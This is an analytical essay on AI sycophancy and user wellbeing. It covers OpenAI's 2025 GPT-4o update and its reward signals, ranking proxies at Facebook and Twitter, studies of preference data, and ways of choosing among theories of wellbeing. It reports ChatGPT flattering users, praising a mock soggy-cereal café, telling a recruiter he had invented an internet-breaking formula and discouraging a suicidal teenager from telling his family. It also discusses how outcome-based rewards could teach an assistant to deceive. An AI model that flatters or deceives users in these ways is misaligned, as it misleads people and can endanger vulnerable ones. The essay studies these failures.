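OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains ChatGPT's models on several reward signals. These cover whether replies are correct, helpful and safe, whether users like them, and whether they follow the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. For the April update, developers added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They also made changes involving fresher data and the model's memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

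A modest change of weights can do this. Suppose the main signal favoured challenging the woman who quarrelled with her sister by 0.5 points, and users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings favoured validating her by 0.85. The combined signal would favour validating her once the ratings had more than about 37% of the weight. These numbers are invented, since OpenAI did not give its own.

The new version did well on offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of questions. It also did well in an A/B test, in which OpenAI gave it to a small number of users and looked at their ratings, choices and usage. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered harm by malicious users. The release process included no test for sycophancy, although the Model Spec discouraged it. OpenAI had written in *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which accompanied the Spec's February 2025 version, that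 it was starting to collect prompts to test how well models follow each principle.

The remaining check was a group of experienced staff who talked to each new model and judged whether it behaved as the Model Spec intended. Some of them reported that this one "felt" slightly off. OpenAI chose the test results over their impression and released the update because the users who tried it had liked it. It later called this decision "the wrong call".

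*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) gives a less flattering account, based on New York Times interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Four of them said that users were more likely to come back daily to this version, which staff called HH. Three said that the team responsible for the chatbot's tone had opened a channel to discuss its sycophancy. OpenAI maintains that its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Whether the concern was specifically about sycophancy matters because a specific warning is harder to dismiss than vague unease.

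On either account, OpenAI had a check whose standard did not come from users' ratings, and it found a conflict. But the company had no rule for handling such a conflict, so favourable metrics could outweigh the testers' impressions. Its managers had some excuse, since those impressions are sometimes wrong and a company that let any doubt stop a release would release very little. They could still have delayed the release to test the model for sycophancy.

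OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April. Users complained at once about absurd flattery. When one mockingly proposed a café that served soggy cereal, ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". The company changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and began restoring an earlier version on Monday. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the restored version was also too sycophantic, but OpenAI kept it to avoid losing that version's gains in maths, science and coding.

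OpenAI also changed its procedures, promising to let behaviour problems block a release even when A/B tests look good. This gives the testers' warnings some authority. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That should help when users eventually see how the advice turned out. It would help less if the assistant had wrongly convinced a woman that her sister was to blame, because she might still be satisfied with the advice years later.

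### Training against flattery

By August 2025, OpenAI had gone further and was training its models to be less sycophantic. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company scored replies to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the score as a reward. On a fixed set of test messages, where lower is better, GPT-5's main chat model scored 0.052, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o. In early tests on real conversations, sycophantic replies were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

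These figures are preliminary and come from OpenAI. The company had also trained the model to do well on a sycophancy score, so its low score on the fixed test is partly expected. The fall in real conversations is more persuasive, although it depends on OpenAI's own definition of sycophancy.

In October, OpenAI updated the model again with the help of more than 170 mental health experts. *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that replies that fell short of the company's desired behaviour had become 65–80% less common. Clinicians know things about distress that a thumbs-up does not record, so their advice is closer to an external standard than anything OpenAI used in April.

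Some users disliked the correction. They found GPT-5 colder and felt that they had lost a friend. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI then let users choose among personalities, including a friendly one. They also report that in October the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. An OpenAI spokeswoman said that the company pays attention to whether users return because this shows that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. Return rates often do reflect usefulness, but employees said that HH had also done well on daily return.

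### What case reports can establish

The Times investigation also found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. Some of the conversations are damning whether or not ChatGPT caused the crisis. For example, it told a corporate recruiter that he had invented a formula that would break the internet, and it discouraged a suicidal teenager from telling his family about his intentions.

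The reports do not show how many of these crises would have happened without the chatbot. Hill and Valentino-DeVries cite an OpenAI estimate that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be about 560,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users. They also cite research suggesting that 5% to 15% of people may be prone to delusional thinking. With so many users, some would become ill while using ChatGPT even if it had no effect on their health. To estimate its effect, researchers would need to know how often similar people became ill without it, or with a less sycophantic version.

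Usage figures also leave the cause unclear. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month, and the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already lonely may have used ChatGPT more. Case reports are still a good reason to investigate, and they can expose harms too rare for a trial of a thousand people to detect.

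### Facebook's change of goal

OpenAI changed course after a public embarrassment, but Facebook had changed its ranking in 2018 partly because of research about wellbeing. Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2024) note in *Positive AI* that Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, said publicly in 2018 that wellbeing should be the goal of AI. In January of that year he announced that the news feed, which selects and orders the posts each user sees, would favour "meaningful social interactions". He expected people to spend less time on the site as a result.

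Two of Facebook's researchers, David Ginsberg and Moira Burke, had summarized the evidence a month earlier. In one experiment, students who spent ten minutes reading Facebook were in a worse mood at the end of the day than students who posted or talked to friends on it. A study by Burke and Robert Kraut of Carnegie Mellon University linked more messages and comments to less loneliness and depression. The benefit came from one-to-one exchanges, particularly with close friends, but broadcasting updates did not have the same effect.

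Van der Maden and colleagues describe a general problem with optimizing for wellbeing, which changes slowly while optimization cycles are fast. Facebook's algorithm ranked posts within seconds, before anyone could measure whether a person felt less lonely, so the company needed a proxy it could count immediately. In 2021, the Wall Street Journal reported from internal documents that a like was worth one point, a simple reshare five and a substantial comment thirty, with adjustments for how closely the people were connected. Before those adjustments, a post with ten substantial comments scored 300, even if the comments were insults, while a post with a hundred likes scored 100.

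The proxy had therefore lost much of what the research had found valuable. According to the documents, Facebook's researchers concluded that misinformation and hostile or violent material were unusually common among reshared posts. Political parties in Europe told the company that they had shifted towards attacking opponents because such posts now reached more people. Staff proposed to stop boosting posts that seemed likely to spread through long chains of resharing. Zuckerberg accepted this for posts about politics and health, but according to an internal memo from 2020, he would not extend it to other posts if that significantly reduced meaningful social interactions, the measure the company had adopted to serve wellbeing.

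Facebook replied that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, and that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before social media existed. That is true, but it does not address the narrower charge that the change rewarded hostile posts. That charge is not fully proven. The parties had an interest in blaming an algorithm for their own tone, and the published documents contain no experiment that compares users' wellbeing under the old and new rankings. Allcott and colleagues paid people to leave Facebook in late 2018, and those people felt better without it. But the experiment took place months after the change, so it cannot show whether the earlier feed was better or worse for them. The documents also suggest that Facebook had a commercial motive for the change, because people had been posting and commenting less in 2017.

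### Asking Twitter users what they wanted to see

Outsiders can sometimes check a ranking system without the company's help, as Milli, Carroll and colleagues did in an audit of Twitter, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025). Twitter's algorithm favoured tweets it predicted people would engage with, for instance by liking or replying. For each participant, the researchers collected the tweets the algorithm had put at the top of the feed and the most recent tweets from accounts the participant followed. They then asked participants about both sets of tweets, including whether they wanted to see tweets like them.

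Participants slightly preferred the algorithm's selection overall, but not its selection of political tweets. The algorithm showed more tweets that expressed anger or attacked the other political side, and participants said these made them feel worse about that side. What people engaged with therefore conflicted with what they said they wanted, and a company that looked only at engagement would not have found this conflict.

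Milli and colleagues also tried ranking the collected tweets by participants' answers. This reduced the anger and hostility, but it may have shown people fewer tweets from those who disagree with them. Whether that is a loss depends on what is good for people. A desire theorist might accept it, while someone who counts understanding other people as a good in itself has some reason to object. The audit did not measure participants' wellbeing, so it gives no direct evidence of which ranking was better for them.

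### Flattery in the comparisons themselves

The GPT-4o episode might suggest that people generally reward chatbots for agreeing with them. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) tested this on three collections of people's comparisons of chatbot replies. Chatbot Arena contains votes by the public on an open website. For HH-RLHF, workers paid by Anthropic chose the more helpful reply as if they had written the request themselves. Community Alignment contains choices by people in five countries, and its designers wanted to capture differences in values.

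The researchers, most of them at Meta, had a language model assess each claim a user made and rate each reply on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The model's labels matched the majority human label in 92% of 299 test examples. For each collection, the researchers took the share of pairs in which the chosen reply was more agreeable than the alternative and subtracted the share in which it was less agreeable.

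| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claim | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral or interpersonal claim | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claim | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement is mostly weak, and some of it is harmless, because people should prefer a reply that agrees with a correct statement. When one of two replies was more agreeable, people chose it about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data do not support the simple explanation that models learn to flatter because annotators generally like agreement.

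The last row is less reassuring for people who ask chatbots about family quarrels, because Chatbot Arena's voters favoured agreement most strongly when the user's moral or interpersonal claim was wrong. Community Alignment's annotators slightly favoured disagreement in those cases, so what a reward model learns about them may depend on the raters, conversations and instructions a developer chooses. The Arena result could also partly reflect differences between models. The two replies in a pair usually come from different models, and voters may have preferred the more agreeable model for some other reason.

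Training could still magnify a weak preference, as it could in the quarrel. At the optimum with $\beta = 0.1$, a 59–41 split would multiply the odds of agreement by about 37. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train models on these comparisons, so they could not measure how much of the preference would remain after real training. Their results are therefore compatible with OpenAI's explanation of the April update, and that update also involved a different source of ratings.

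Some inappropriate agreement also arises after training. In one experiment, putting a short profile of the user directly before a question increased it by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models, ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. OpenAI had also noticed that memory sometimes made the effects of sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that memory broadly increased sycophancy.

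### What the companies say they want for users

OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, both publish documents that describe how an assistant should treat its users' interests. Neither company adopts a philosophical theory of wellbeing, but their documents resemble different ones.

*Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that OpenAI does not want its models to pursue the benefit of humanity on their own initiative. If models chose which instructions to follow based on OpenAI's view of what is good for society, the company writes, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". Models should instead follow instructions in a set order of authority, within safety limits. OpenAI also commits to optimizing replies for users' benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". This commitment depends a good deal on the meaning of "non-beneficial", which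 the company does not define.

This is closest to a desire theory that gives priority to what users say they want. The Model Spec protects users from some of their weaker wishes by ruling out white lies that amount to sycophancy and go against a user's best interest. But users can override the defaults of truthfulness and objectivity with an explicit instruction. The woman could presumably tell ChatGPT to argue only her side, and it should comply.

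Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, gives welfare a more direct role. It says Claude should consider users' long-term flourishing as well as their immediate wishes, and should avoid encouraging reliance that is not in a person's genuine interest. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection, which is a test of informed preference. The constitution also says Claude can draw on humanity's accumulated wisdom about being a good presence in someone's life. This part looks more like an objective list, because honesty, connection with other people and personal growth count in favour of a reply, while flattery, isolation and paternalism count against it.

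The two parts can conflict. Suppose a man has thought carefully about it and would rather talk to Claude every evening than see his friends. The test of reflection permits this, while the list counts against it. Anthropic's advice for someone who relies on Claude for emotional support is to give the support and show concern that the person has other good sources of it. That seems sensible, but it leaves much to the model's judgement. (Whether a company has the standing to set such a standard at all is a separate question.)

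Both documents affect training through judgements about particular replies. OpenAI treats agreement with the Model Spec as one factor in setting rewards. Anthropic uses its constitution to generate and grade training examples. The grader, whether a person or a model, has to interpret words such as "supportive", and a second experiment by Bhattacharjee and colleagues shows how this can go wrong. They picked twenty admirable values that seemed likely to lead a model judge towards flattery, and had a language model write grading instructions for each without mentioning sycophancy. The instructions for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

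The researchers then trained a small model on each set of instructions, and on opposite instructions that favored the contrary value. Models trained for the values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for those trained for the opposites and 37.9% for those trained with a neutral judge. The effect is small, and training for randomly chosen values raised the rate in some cases and lowered it in others. Still, even if a company writes a good standard, its graders could apply part of it in a way that again rewards agreement.

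### What outsiders can verify

Anyone can read the two documents and test whether a model's replies match them. OpenAI released a set of tests for the Model Spec (Guo and Wolfe, 2026), and in *SpecEval* (2025) outside researchers tried to check whether models follow their developers' published rules. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec, partly because it describes behaviour the company is still working towards. OpenAI also reports that newer models comply better, though a small part of the improvement comes from judging older models by newer rules.

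Outsiders cannot see how much weight each reward signal receives, what the A/B tests found, or how often staff object to a release and are overruled. Some testers' doubts about the April update became public only because OpenAI chose to mention them and employees talked to reporters. Even perfect compliance would show only that replies match the company's description of good behaviour, not that users' lives go better. A high score on Gloo's benchmark has the same limitation.

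Companies could find out more from the A/B tests they already run. These tests can assign users to versions at random, so a company would mainly have to ask both groups about their lives some weeks later. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.20 standard deviations, like the loss of social satisfaction in Ibrahim and colleagues' trial, it would need answers from about 400 people in each group. For a difference a tenth as large, it would need about 39,000 in each, a tiny fraction of the 500 million people who were using ChatGPT each week when OpenAI withdrew the update. Delay would probably be a bigger problem than sample size. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, so a three-month follow-up would often have finished after the next version was released.

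## Disagreement about wellbeing and the risk of imposing one view

A company that followed up with its users would still have to decide what to ask them, and that depends on what wellbeing is. If it then adjusted its assistant to fit one theory, hundreds of millions of people would get advice shaped by a view of the good life that many of them reject.

### How deep the disagreement goes

*Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) reports a 2020 survey of academic philosophers. Of the nearly 1,000 who answered a question about wellbeing, 53% endorsed objective list theories, 19% desire theories and 13% hedonism, while 20% gave some other answer. Respondents could endorse more than one view. Those who endorsed objective list theories may have very different lists in mind. The Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) points out that there are too many variants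 to speak of *the* objective list theory.

On a separate question, 77% of respondents said they would not enter Nozick's experience machine. That fits the low support for hedonism, although a hedonist might also refuse because of duties to people outside the machine.

The survey probably understates the disagreement. Only 23% of the philosophers invited completed it, more than half of those who did worked in the United States, and Bourget and Chalmers left out questions from non-Western traditions. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) contrasts Confucian traditions, which stress harmony and obligations to others, with Buddhist ones, which treat flourishing as liberation from craving. The Buddhist view is nearly the opposite of the theory that people fare well by getting what they want. Philosophers also seem unlikely to converge soon. Among those who answered both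 this survey and one in 2009, most net shifts of opinion on the shared questions were under two percentage points.

Surveys of the general public show how differently people's lives go, whatever they think wellbeing is. *The Global Flourishing Study* (2025), which Tyler VanderWeele co-leads, follows more than 200,000 people in 22 countries. According to *The psychometric network of individual flourishing*, the study's twelve components of flourishing mostly go together, but the strength of the links varies a good deal between countries, especially those between life satisfaction, happiness and mental health. If a developer used any one of these three in place of the others, it would work much better in some countries than in others.

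Countries also do well in different ways. Harvard University reports that people in richer countries tend to rate their lives more highly and feel more financially secure, but that meaning and purpose appear to be lower where GDP per person is higher. According to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, flourishing still roughly follows the traditional U-shape over a lifetime in India, Egypt, Kenya and Japan, but not in the United States, Britain, Australia or Brazil.

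Open Forum's *The golden years* notes that some of these differences may come from translation of the questionnaire or different understandings of its topics, and that the study collected no data from low-income countries.

### Disagreement about the goal and about the means

The study measures how people are doing on a list of things that its designers chose, so none of this shows that Kenyans and Britons hold different theories of wellbeing. Some of the study's contributors write in Live Science's *What does it take for people to flourish?* that flourishing means a person's whole life is good, including her home, neighbourhood and friends, not just how she feels. A hedonist could agree that all of these are worth measuring, but only because they affect how people feel.

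Suppose a widower chats with an assistant every evening and has stopped ringing his old friends. One of his daughters thinks he would be happier if he saw them. Another thinks the assistant cheers him up more than they ever did. Researchers could help settle the daughters' disagreement by following similar men who did and didn't get back in touch with their friends. The widower's son thinks friendship is good for his father even if evenings with the assistant are more pleasant. No follow-up study could settle the son's disagreement with a hedonist, because they could agree on every fact about the widower's moods and still disagree about his wellbeing.

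A useful test is therefore to ask whether people would still disagree if they knew all the facts. Many disagreements about practical advice would probably disappear. Gabriel thinks that people disagree about wellbeing within fairly narrow limits, since most accept that health, education, relationships and autonomy are among its core elements. That seems right, but people who accept the same elements can still disagree about whether they are parts of a good life or only causes of one, and can give them very different weights. These differences matter most in cases like the widower's, where more of one element means less of another.

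### Fair principles in place of a true theory

Gabriel gives two reasons for not waiting for philosophers to find the true moral theory so that developers can build it into AI. Both reasons also apply to theories of wellbeing. First, he doubts that any single theory we have captures the whole truth, because each has implications that are hard to accept or leaves too much open. Second, even someone who had found the truth could not expect to convince everyone else. The political philosopher John Rawls argued that reasonable people will continue to hold different beliefs about how to live, and that evidence and argument will not lead them all to agree. A developer who built one doctrine into a powerful AI would therefore be imposing it on people who had good reasons to reject it.

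Gabriel's alternative is to look for principles that people could accept as fair while continuing to disagree. He discusses three ways of finding them.

People may already agree on some principles for different reasons, which Rawls called an overlapping consensus. Gabriel's main example is human rights, which some people support because they think life is sacred and others because rights reduce harm. But people who agree on the wording of a principle may still disagree about what it means. Gabriel cites a review of 84 documents on AI ethics that found convergence on five principles, including transparency and fairness, but large differences in how people interpreted them. Companies wrote the largest share of the documents, and few came from Africa or South America. An agreement that AI should "support human flourishing" would be even easier to reach, but it would be so vague that it would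 allow a developer to do almost anything.

Rawls also proposed asking what people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own beliefs or their place in society. Someone behind the veil might turn out to be the doctor who goes to a remote clinic knowing she will be less happy there, in which case they would hardly want an assistant that worked only to increase pleasure. They might also turn out to be a woman who had learned to expect contempt, and then they might be glad if somebody checked whether the assistant was making things worse. People behind the veil therefore seem to have reason to want some kind of check, but not an assistant that pursues a single theory. Gabriel thinks they would also want opportunities for human control, because they would know that they had lives of their own to lead.

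The third approach is to combine people's actual views, by voting or by a formula. Its advantage is that it asks people instead of guessing what they would accept. However, individual preferences are often inconsistent, and economists have proved that every rule for combining rankings violates at least one mild condition of reasonableness. People can avoid some of the problems with formulas by discussing principles and then voting on them, but the majority may still choose a standard that the minority finds oppressive.

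### Paternalism and the claim to be neutral

People could still object to paternalism even if everyone agreed about wellbeing. A smoker may accept that smoking is bad for her and still resent an assistant that steers every conversation towards quitting. Laukkonen and colleagues warn that a system built to encourage flourishing could rely on hidden beliefs about what matters, push people towards a small set of values and justify this as kindness.

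Training on outcomes might also teach an assistant to lie. In *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) point out that false beliefs are sometimes good for people. A patient who overestimates a treatment is more likely to keep taking it, and a runner with an inflated view of her ability may train harder. If developers rewarded an assistant only for how people's lives turned out, it could learn to encourage such beliefs. Kazeev and Phan call this the mirror image of sycophancy, since the assistant would deceive people to improve their lives rather than to win their approval. They conclude that honesty has to limit what an assistant may do for a good outcome, rather than be weighed against that outcome. Developers who train on hindsight, as Liang and colleagues did, would need a similar limit.

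A developer who tries to stay out of arguments about the good life by giving people what they want still takes a side, because it is disputed whether satisfying people's preferences is what is good for them. Fewer than one in five of the philosophers in Bourget and Chalmers's survey favour any kind of desire theory. *Life satisfaction and its discontents* (Plant, 2025) argues that only one type of theory really lets individuals decide what makes their lives go well. This type includes life-satisfaction theories and the desire theories that count only desires about one's life as a whole, which Plant thinks are the same.

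Defenders of deference have a good reply, which is that the decision is the smoker's to make even if she makes it badly. This is a principle about who decides, so it doesn't require them to claim that getting what she wants is good for her. People with different theories of wellbeing, including hedonists and list theorists, could all endorse it.

The charge of paternalism is about overriding the user's own choices, but a reward model mostly learns from other people's. If 70 of 100 raters prefer the reply that validates the woman who quarrelled with her sister, developers who correct the model's preference for flattery override the raters, not a choice she has made. If she then asks the assistant to argue her side and it refuses for her own good, that is paternalism. The objection is therefore much stronger against corrections that make the assistant refuse what a user asks for than against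 those that only override raters' preferences.

Deferring to users' wishes also doesn't settle how an assistant should behave when a user hasn't expressed one. Every assistant has a default manner, and many people probably never change it. A company that keeps the manner that earned the best ratings still affects how people's lives go. In Ibrahim and colleagues' trial, the people with the best-liked chatbot became slightly less satisfied with their friends and families.

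Even if no default is neutral, some interfere with people much more than others. An assistant that tells a woman it has heard only one side of her quarrel with her sister leaves her free to cut off contact. She has much less freedom if the assistant withholds the best reasons for cutting off contact because it expects her to act on them. Developers can usually choose forms of influence that people can see and reject.

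### Three proposals from 2026

Laukkonen and colleagues, several of whom work at Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic, want AI systems to actively promote flourishing, but by many different standards, because they believe any central attempt to define the good life will end in paternalism or authoritarianism. In their proposal, companies would supply safe, easily adapted models, and users, communities and professional bodies would write the standards. For example, parents might buy a homeschooling package from an educational charity, or an online community might set the personality of the assistants its members use. A group that disliked a standard could copy and change it, or leave.

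Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, make a smaller request, that companies keep their ordinary assistants but also offer at least one mode that people can turn on for help with their long-term wellbeing. A user would choose whether the assistant acts as a concierge that does what she asks, a collaborator that thinks with her, or a coach that challenges her. It would briefly explain why whenever it pushed back, and she could overrule it or turn the mode off.

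Anderson and colleagues give the example of a user who keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" is a reasonable reply on any one evening, but weeks of such replies may keep her from being honest with herself. Developers would therefore judge whole series of conversations, by following up on whether people regretted their decisions or made progress towards their goals.

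Kazeev and Phan want every assistant to meet the same minimum standard, which is to solve the user's problem while staying accurate, honest and lawful. Beyond that, an assistant could adapt to local customs and to legitimate differences in values, such as how much weight to give to family or independence. The minimum standard is not a theory of wellbeing. In its defense, they argue that evaluators can check each part against something other than approval, such as whether a claim is true or a business plan produces a business.

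| Proposal | Who sets the standard | Who can refuse it | People who would benefit but don't opt in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laukkonen and colleagues | Users, communities and professional bodies, within safety limits | Anyone free to change the standard or leave | Keep the standard that they or their community chose |
| Anderson and colleagues | The company chooses the measures, and the user chooses the role and goals | Any user, at any time | Keep the ordinary assistant |
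| Kazeev and Phan | Developers, using public benchmarks that others can challenge | No user | Get the floor anyway, but no help beyond it |

Communities know things about their members that a distant company does not, and they can help write rules for AI. Laukkonen and colleagues describe a project in which a demographically representative group of a thousand people drafted principles for an Anthropic model. The resulting model was less biased and did equally well on standard tests. But a community can also impose its view of the good life. The cheerful woman who turned down a reading class grew up where girls did not go to school, and her neighbours might well write a standard that agrees with her decision. Her right to leave does little for her if she can't support herself elsewhere, and a child can't refuse the homeschooling package.

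Laukkonen and colleagues partly anticipate this. They want the whole system to protect liberty and pluralism, and they admit that designers cannot avoid taking sides when values are fundamentally opposed. This concession is sensible, but it means somebody still has to set a standard for all the communities.

A market in standards could also bring back the problem of approval. Ibrahim and colleagues offered people three styles of chatbot, and the sycophantic one was the most popular. If customers chose standards in the same way, the package that flattered them might sell best. Laukkonen and colleagues suggest that independent auditors check whether a model upholds the values it advertises. Such audits would expose a "candid friend" package that flatters people, but they would do nothing about one that openly promises to take their side.

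Anderson and colleagues say they are not committed to any philosophical theory, but their measures still favour some views over others. For example, a woman who has learned to expect contempt may regret nothing, so a mode designed to reduce regret would not need to challenge that expectation. Companies would at least have to publish what the mode is for and how they test it, so users and auditors could object.

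The larger problem with an opt-in mode is that the people who choose a coach probably already suspect they need one. Someone who is sure his sister is entirely to blame will see no reason to turn it on. Companies could reach more of these people by having everyone choose a role before their first conversation about a personal matter. Anderson and colleagues concede that defaults, labels and wording would still steer people, and want auditors to examine these too. Even so, some of those who would benefit most from a coach will use their right under this proposal to choose the concierge.

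Kazeev and Phan's floor avoids this gap because it applies to everyone. It would stop an assistant from assuring the woman, without evidence, that her sister had told their parents about her debts. But it would not determine whether her life is better with her sister in it. Kazeev and Phan let the user's goal define success, and they treat the choice between contested goals as a legitimate difference in values.

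The floor may also do less than Kazeev and Phan want. They cite estimates that about 30% of adults worldwide think physical punishment is necessary to raise a child properly, and they present this as a value that AI should not adopt. Yet hitting a child at home is legal in more than 130 jurisdictions, and an assistant could give a parent accurate, honest and competent advice on making a child obey. Kazeev and Phan could reply that these parents are mistaken about what a child needs, so accuracy alone would count against the advice. That reply works for parents who hit their children because they believe it helps them, but not for a parent who cares more about obedience than about the child's health. To rule out the advice in that case, the floor would need to include something about the child's wellbeing.

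A company could combine parts of all three proposals by building an assistant that is honest with everyone but challenges only those who ask. The woman who has learned to expect contempt would get accurate answers, but little else if she never asked for a coach and her community saw nothing wrong. To do more for her, the company would have to act on a theory of wellbeing that she had not chosen and that might be false.

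### Deciding without knowing which theory is true

The widower's case is a simpler example of such a decision. Suppose a developer is considering a correction that would make the assistant keep its evening chats with him short and encourage him to ring his old friends. If hedonism is true, the correction makes him worse off by 2 units, because he now finds his friends hard work. If an informed desire theory is true, he gains 1 unit, because he would slightly prefer the life with friends if he saw both lives clearly. If an objective list theory is true, he gains 4 units.

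The developer isn't sure which theory is true, so she gives each a credence, a probability reflecting her confidence in it. She then multiplies the gain under each theory by her credence in that theory and adds the results. The last column repeats the calculation with hedonism's numbers tripled.

| Theory | Credence | Gain | Credence × gain | With hedonism tripled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | 0.3 | −2 | −0.6 | −1.8 |
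| Informed desire | 0.4 | +1 | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| Objective list | 0.3 | +4 | +1.2 | +1.2 |
| Total | | | **+1.0** | **−0.2** |

The first total favours the correction and the second counts against it, although nothing about the widower has changed. A hedonist has no reason to prefer either set of numbers. If the developer triples every hedonist score, the options keep the same order and the same relative distances, so both versions express the same theory. The choice of scale matters only when she adds these scores to those of other theories. She then needs to know how much pleasure matters if hedonism is true, compared with how much friendship matters if a list theory is true, and neither theory contains the answer. The decision changes once hedonism's scale is more than about 2.7 times the original, and she may have no good reason to think it should be above or below that.

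She could try to put the theories on a common scale by giving each the same range from its worst option to its best, as Peitler and Schlag do for a person's selves at different times. With only two options, correcting the assistant or leaving it alone, the difference in value between them is then the same size under every theory. The decision becomes a vote weighted by her credence in each theory, and correcting the assistant wins by 0.7 to 0.3.

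But the answer depends on which options she includes. Suppose she adds a year of free grief counselling, which would make no difference to the widower on hedonism but would be worth 10 units on the desire theory and 40 on the list theory. The gains of 1 and 4 from the correction now cover only a tenth of each range, while the loss of 2 still covers the whole of hedonism's. Compared with leaving the assistant alone, the correction therefore scores

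$$0.3\times(-1) + 0.4\times 0.1 + 0.3\times 0.1 = -0.23.$$

The correction now looks worse than doing nothing, even if nobody can actually pay for the counselling.

A weighted vote that always compares just two options would avoid this, but it ignores how much is at stake, so it would approve a correction that was slightly good on two theories and disastrous on the third.

The developer could instead require every theory to support a correction, or at least not to count against it. This unanimity rule needs no common scale. It would allow the assistant to question the woman's false belief about her sister, because all three theories tend to favour doing so, but it would block the correction for the widower because it would leave him worse off according to hedonism. The rule treats the present assistant as the safe choice, even though leaving it unchanged makes him 1 or 4 units worse off on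 the other two theories. If leaving it unchanged also needed unanimous support, the developer couldn't do that either. The rule gives an answer only because it makes the existing assistant the default, and in this case training on approval may have produced that assistant.

Different people will also start from different credences. Someone with credences of 0.7 in hedonism, 0.2 in the desire theory and 0.1 in the list theory gets −0.8 on the original scale and would reject the correction. If the developer took her credences from Bourget and Chalmers's survey, leaving out the other answers, she would get about +2.4. But Bourget and Chalmers do not claim that philosophers' opinions are a guide to the truth, and the survey would not give the widower a reason to accept the result. Gabriel similarly argues that a person who weighs moral theories by their probability still has to justify her conclusion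 to people with different but reasonable credences.

An option that depends less on the scales may therefore be better. For example, the assistant could mention once that the widower no longer talks about his friends, and offer to help him get back in touch. Suppose this is worth 0 units on hedonism, 0.5 on the desire theory and 1 on the list theory. Its expected value is +0.5, and tripling hedonism's numbers doesn't change that. This is less than the +1.0 that the full correction seemed to offer, but it leaves him no worse off on any of the theories, and he can say no.

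### Why an alarm needs less agreement

Much of this difficulty comes from using theories of wellbeing to decide what an assistant should do. An alarm, which only flags cases for human review, avoids most of it. The developer could flag the widower's case because, on at least one theory she takes seriously, the evening chats are making his life worse. Tripling the numbers hedonism assigns would not change the flag. A review would take away some of the widower's privacy, but the developer could ask his permission first.

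People who disagree about wellbeing could also support the same alarm. Suppose it goes off when users report that late conversations keep them from getting enough sleep. A hedonist may support it because tired people are often miserable, a desire theorist because few people want to be exhausted, and a list theorist because health is on the list. This is an overlapping consensus of the kind Gabriel describes, and it is more specific than an agreement to support flourishing.

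Developers would still have to choose which alarms to use. Suppose they used all twelve components from *The Global Flourishing Study* as alarms, and each independently flagged 5% of conversations. Then $1 - 0.95^{12}$, or about 46%, of conversations would need review. The share would be lower in practice because people who do badly on one component tend to do badly on others, but reviewers could easily have more conversations than they could read.

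A replacement target, which takes over from the raters' comparisons in training, requires far more agreement. To score every reply, the developer would have to settle the weights, scales and credences that the widower's case leaves open. Training would also push the assistant towards extremes, where the theories differ most. An assistant trained only to give the widower pleasure might become such pleasant company that he stopped ringing other people. One trained on a list with friendship at the top might keep urging him to see people he no longer liked. Either mistake would affect every user at once, without a reviewer having looked at the case first.

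Reviewers need some view of the good life to judge the cases an alarm flags, so a company that hired them all from one city could impose the view common there. It would do better to choose reviewers who disagree about wellbeing. Reviewers also have an advantage over a theory because they can consider facts about the particular person. The widower may have dropped his friends because they were unkind to his wife, or because he is too ashamed of his grief to ring them. If the reviewers can't tell which, the assistant can ask him whether he misses them.
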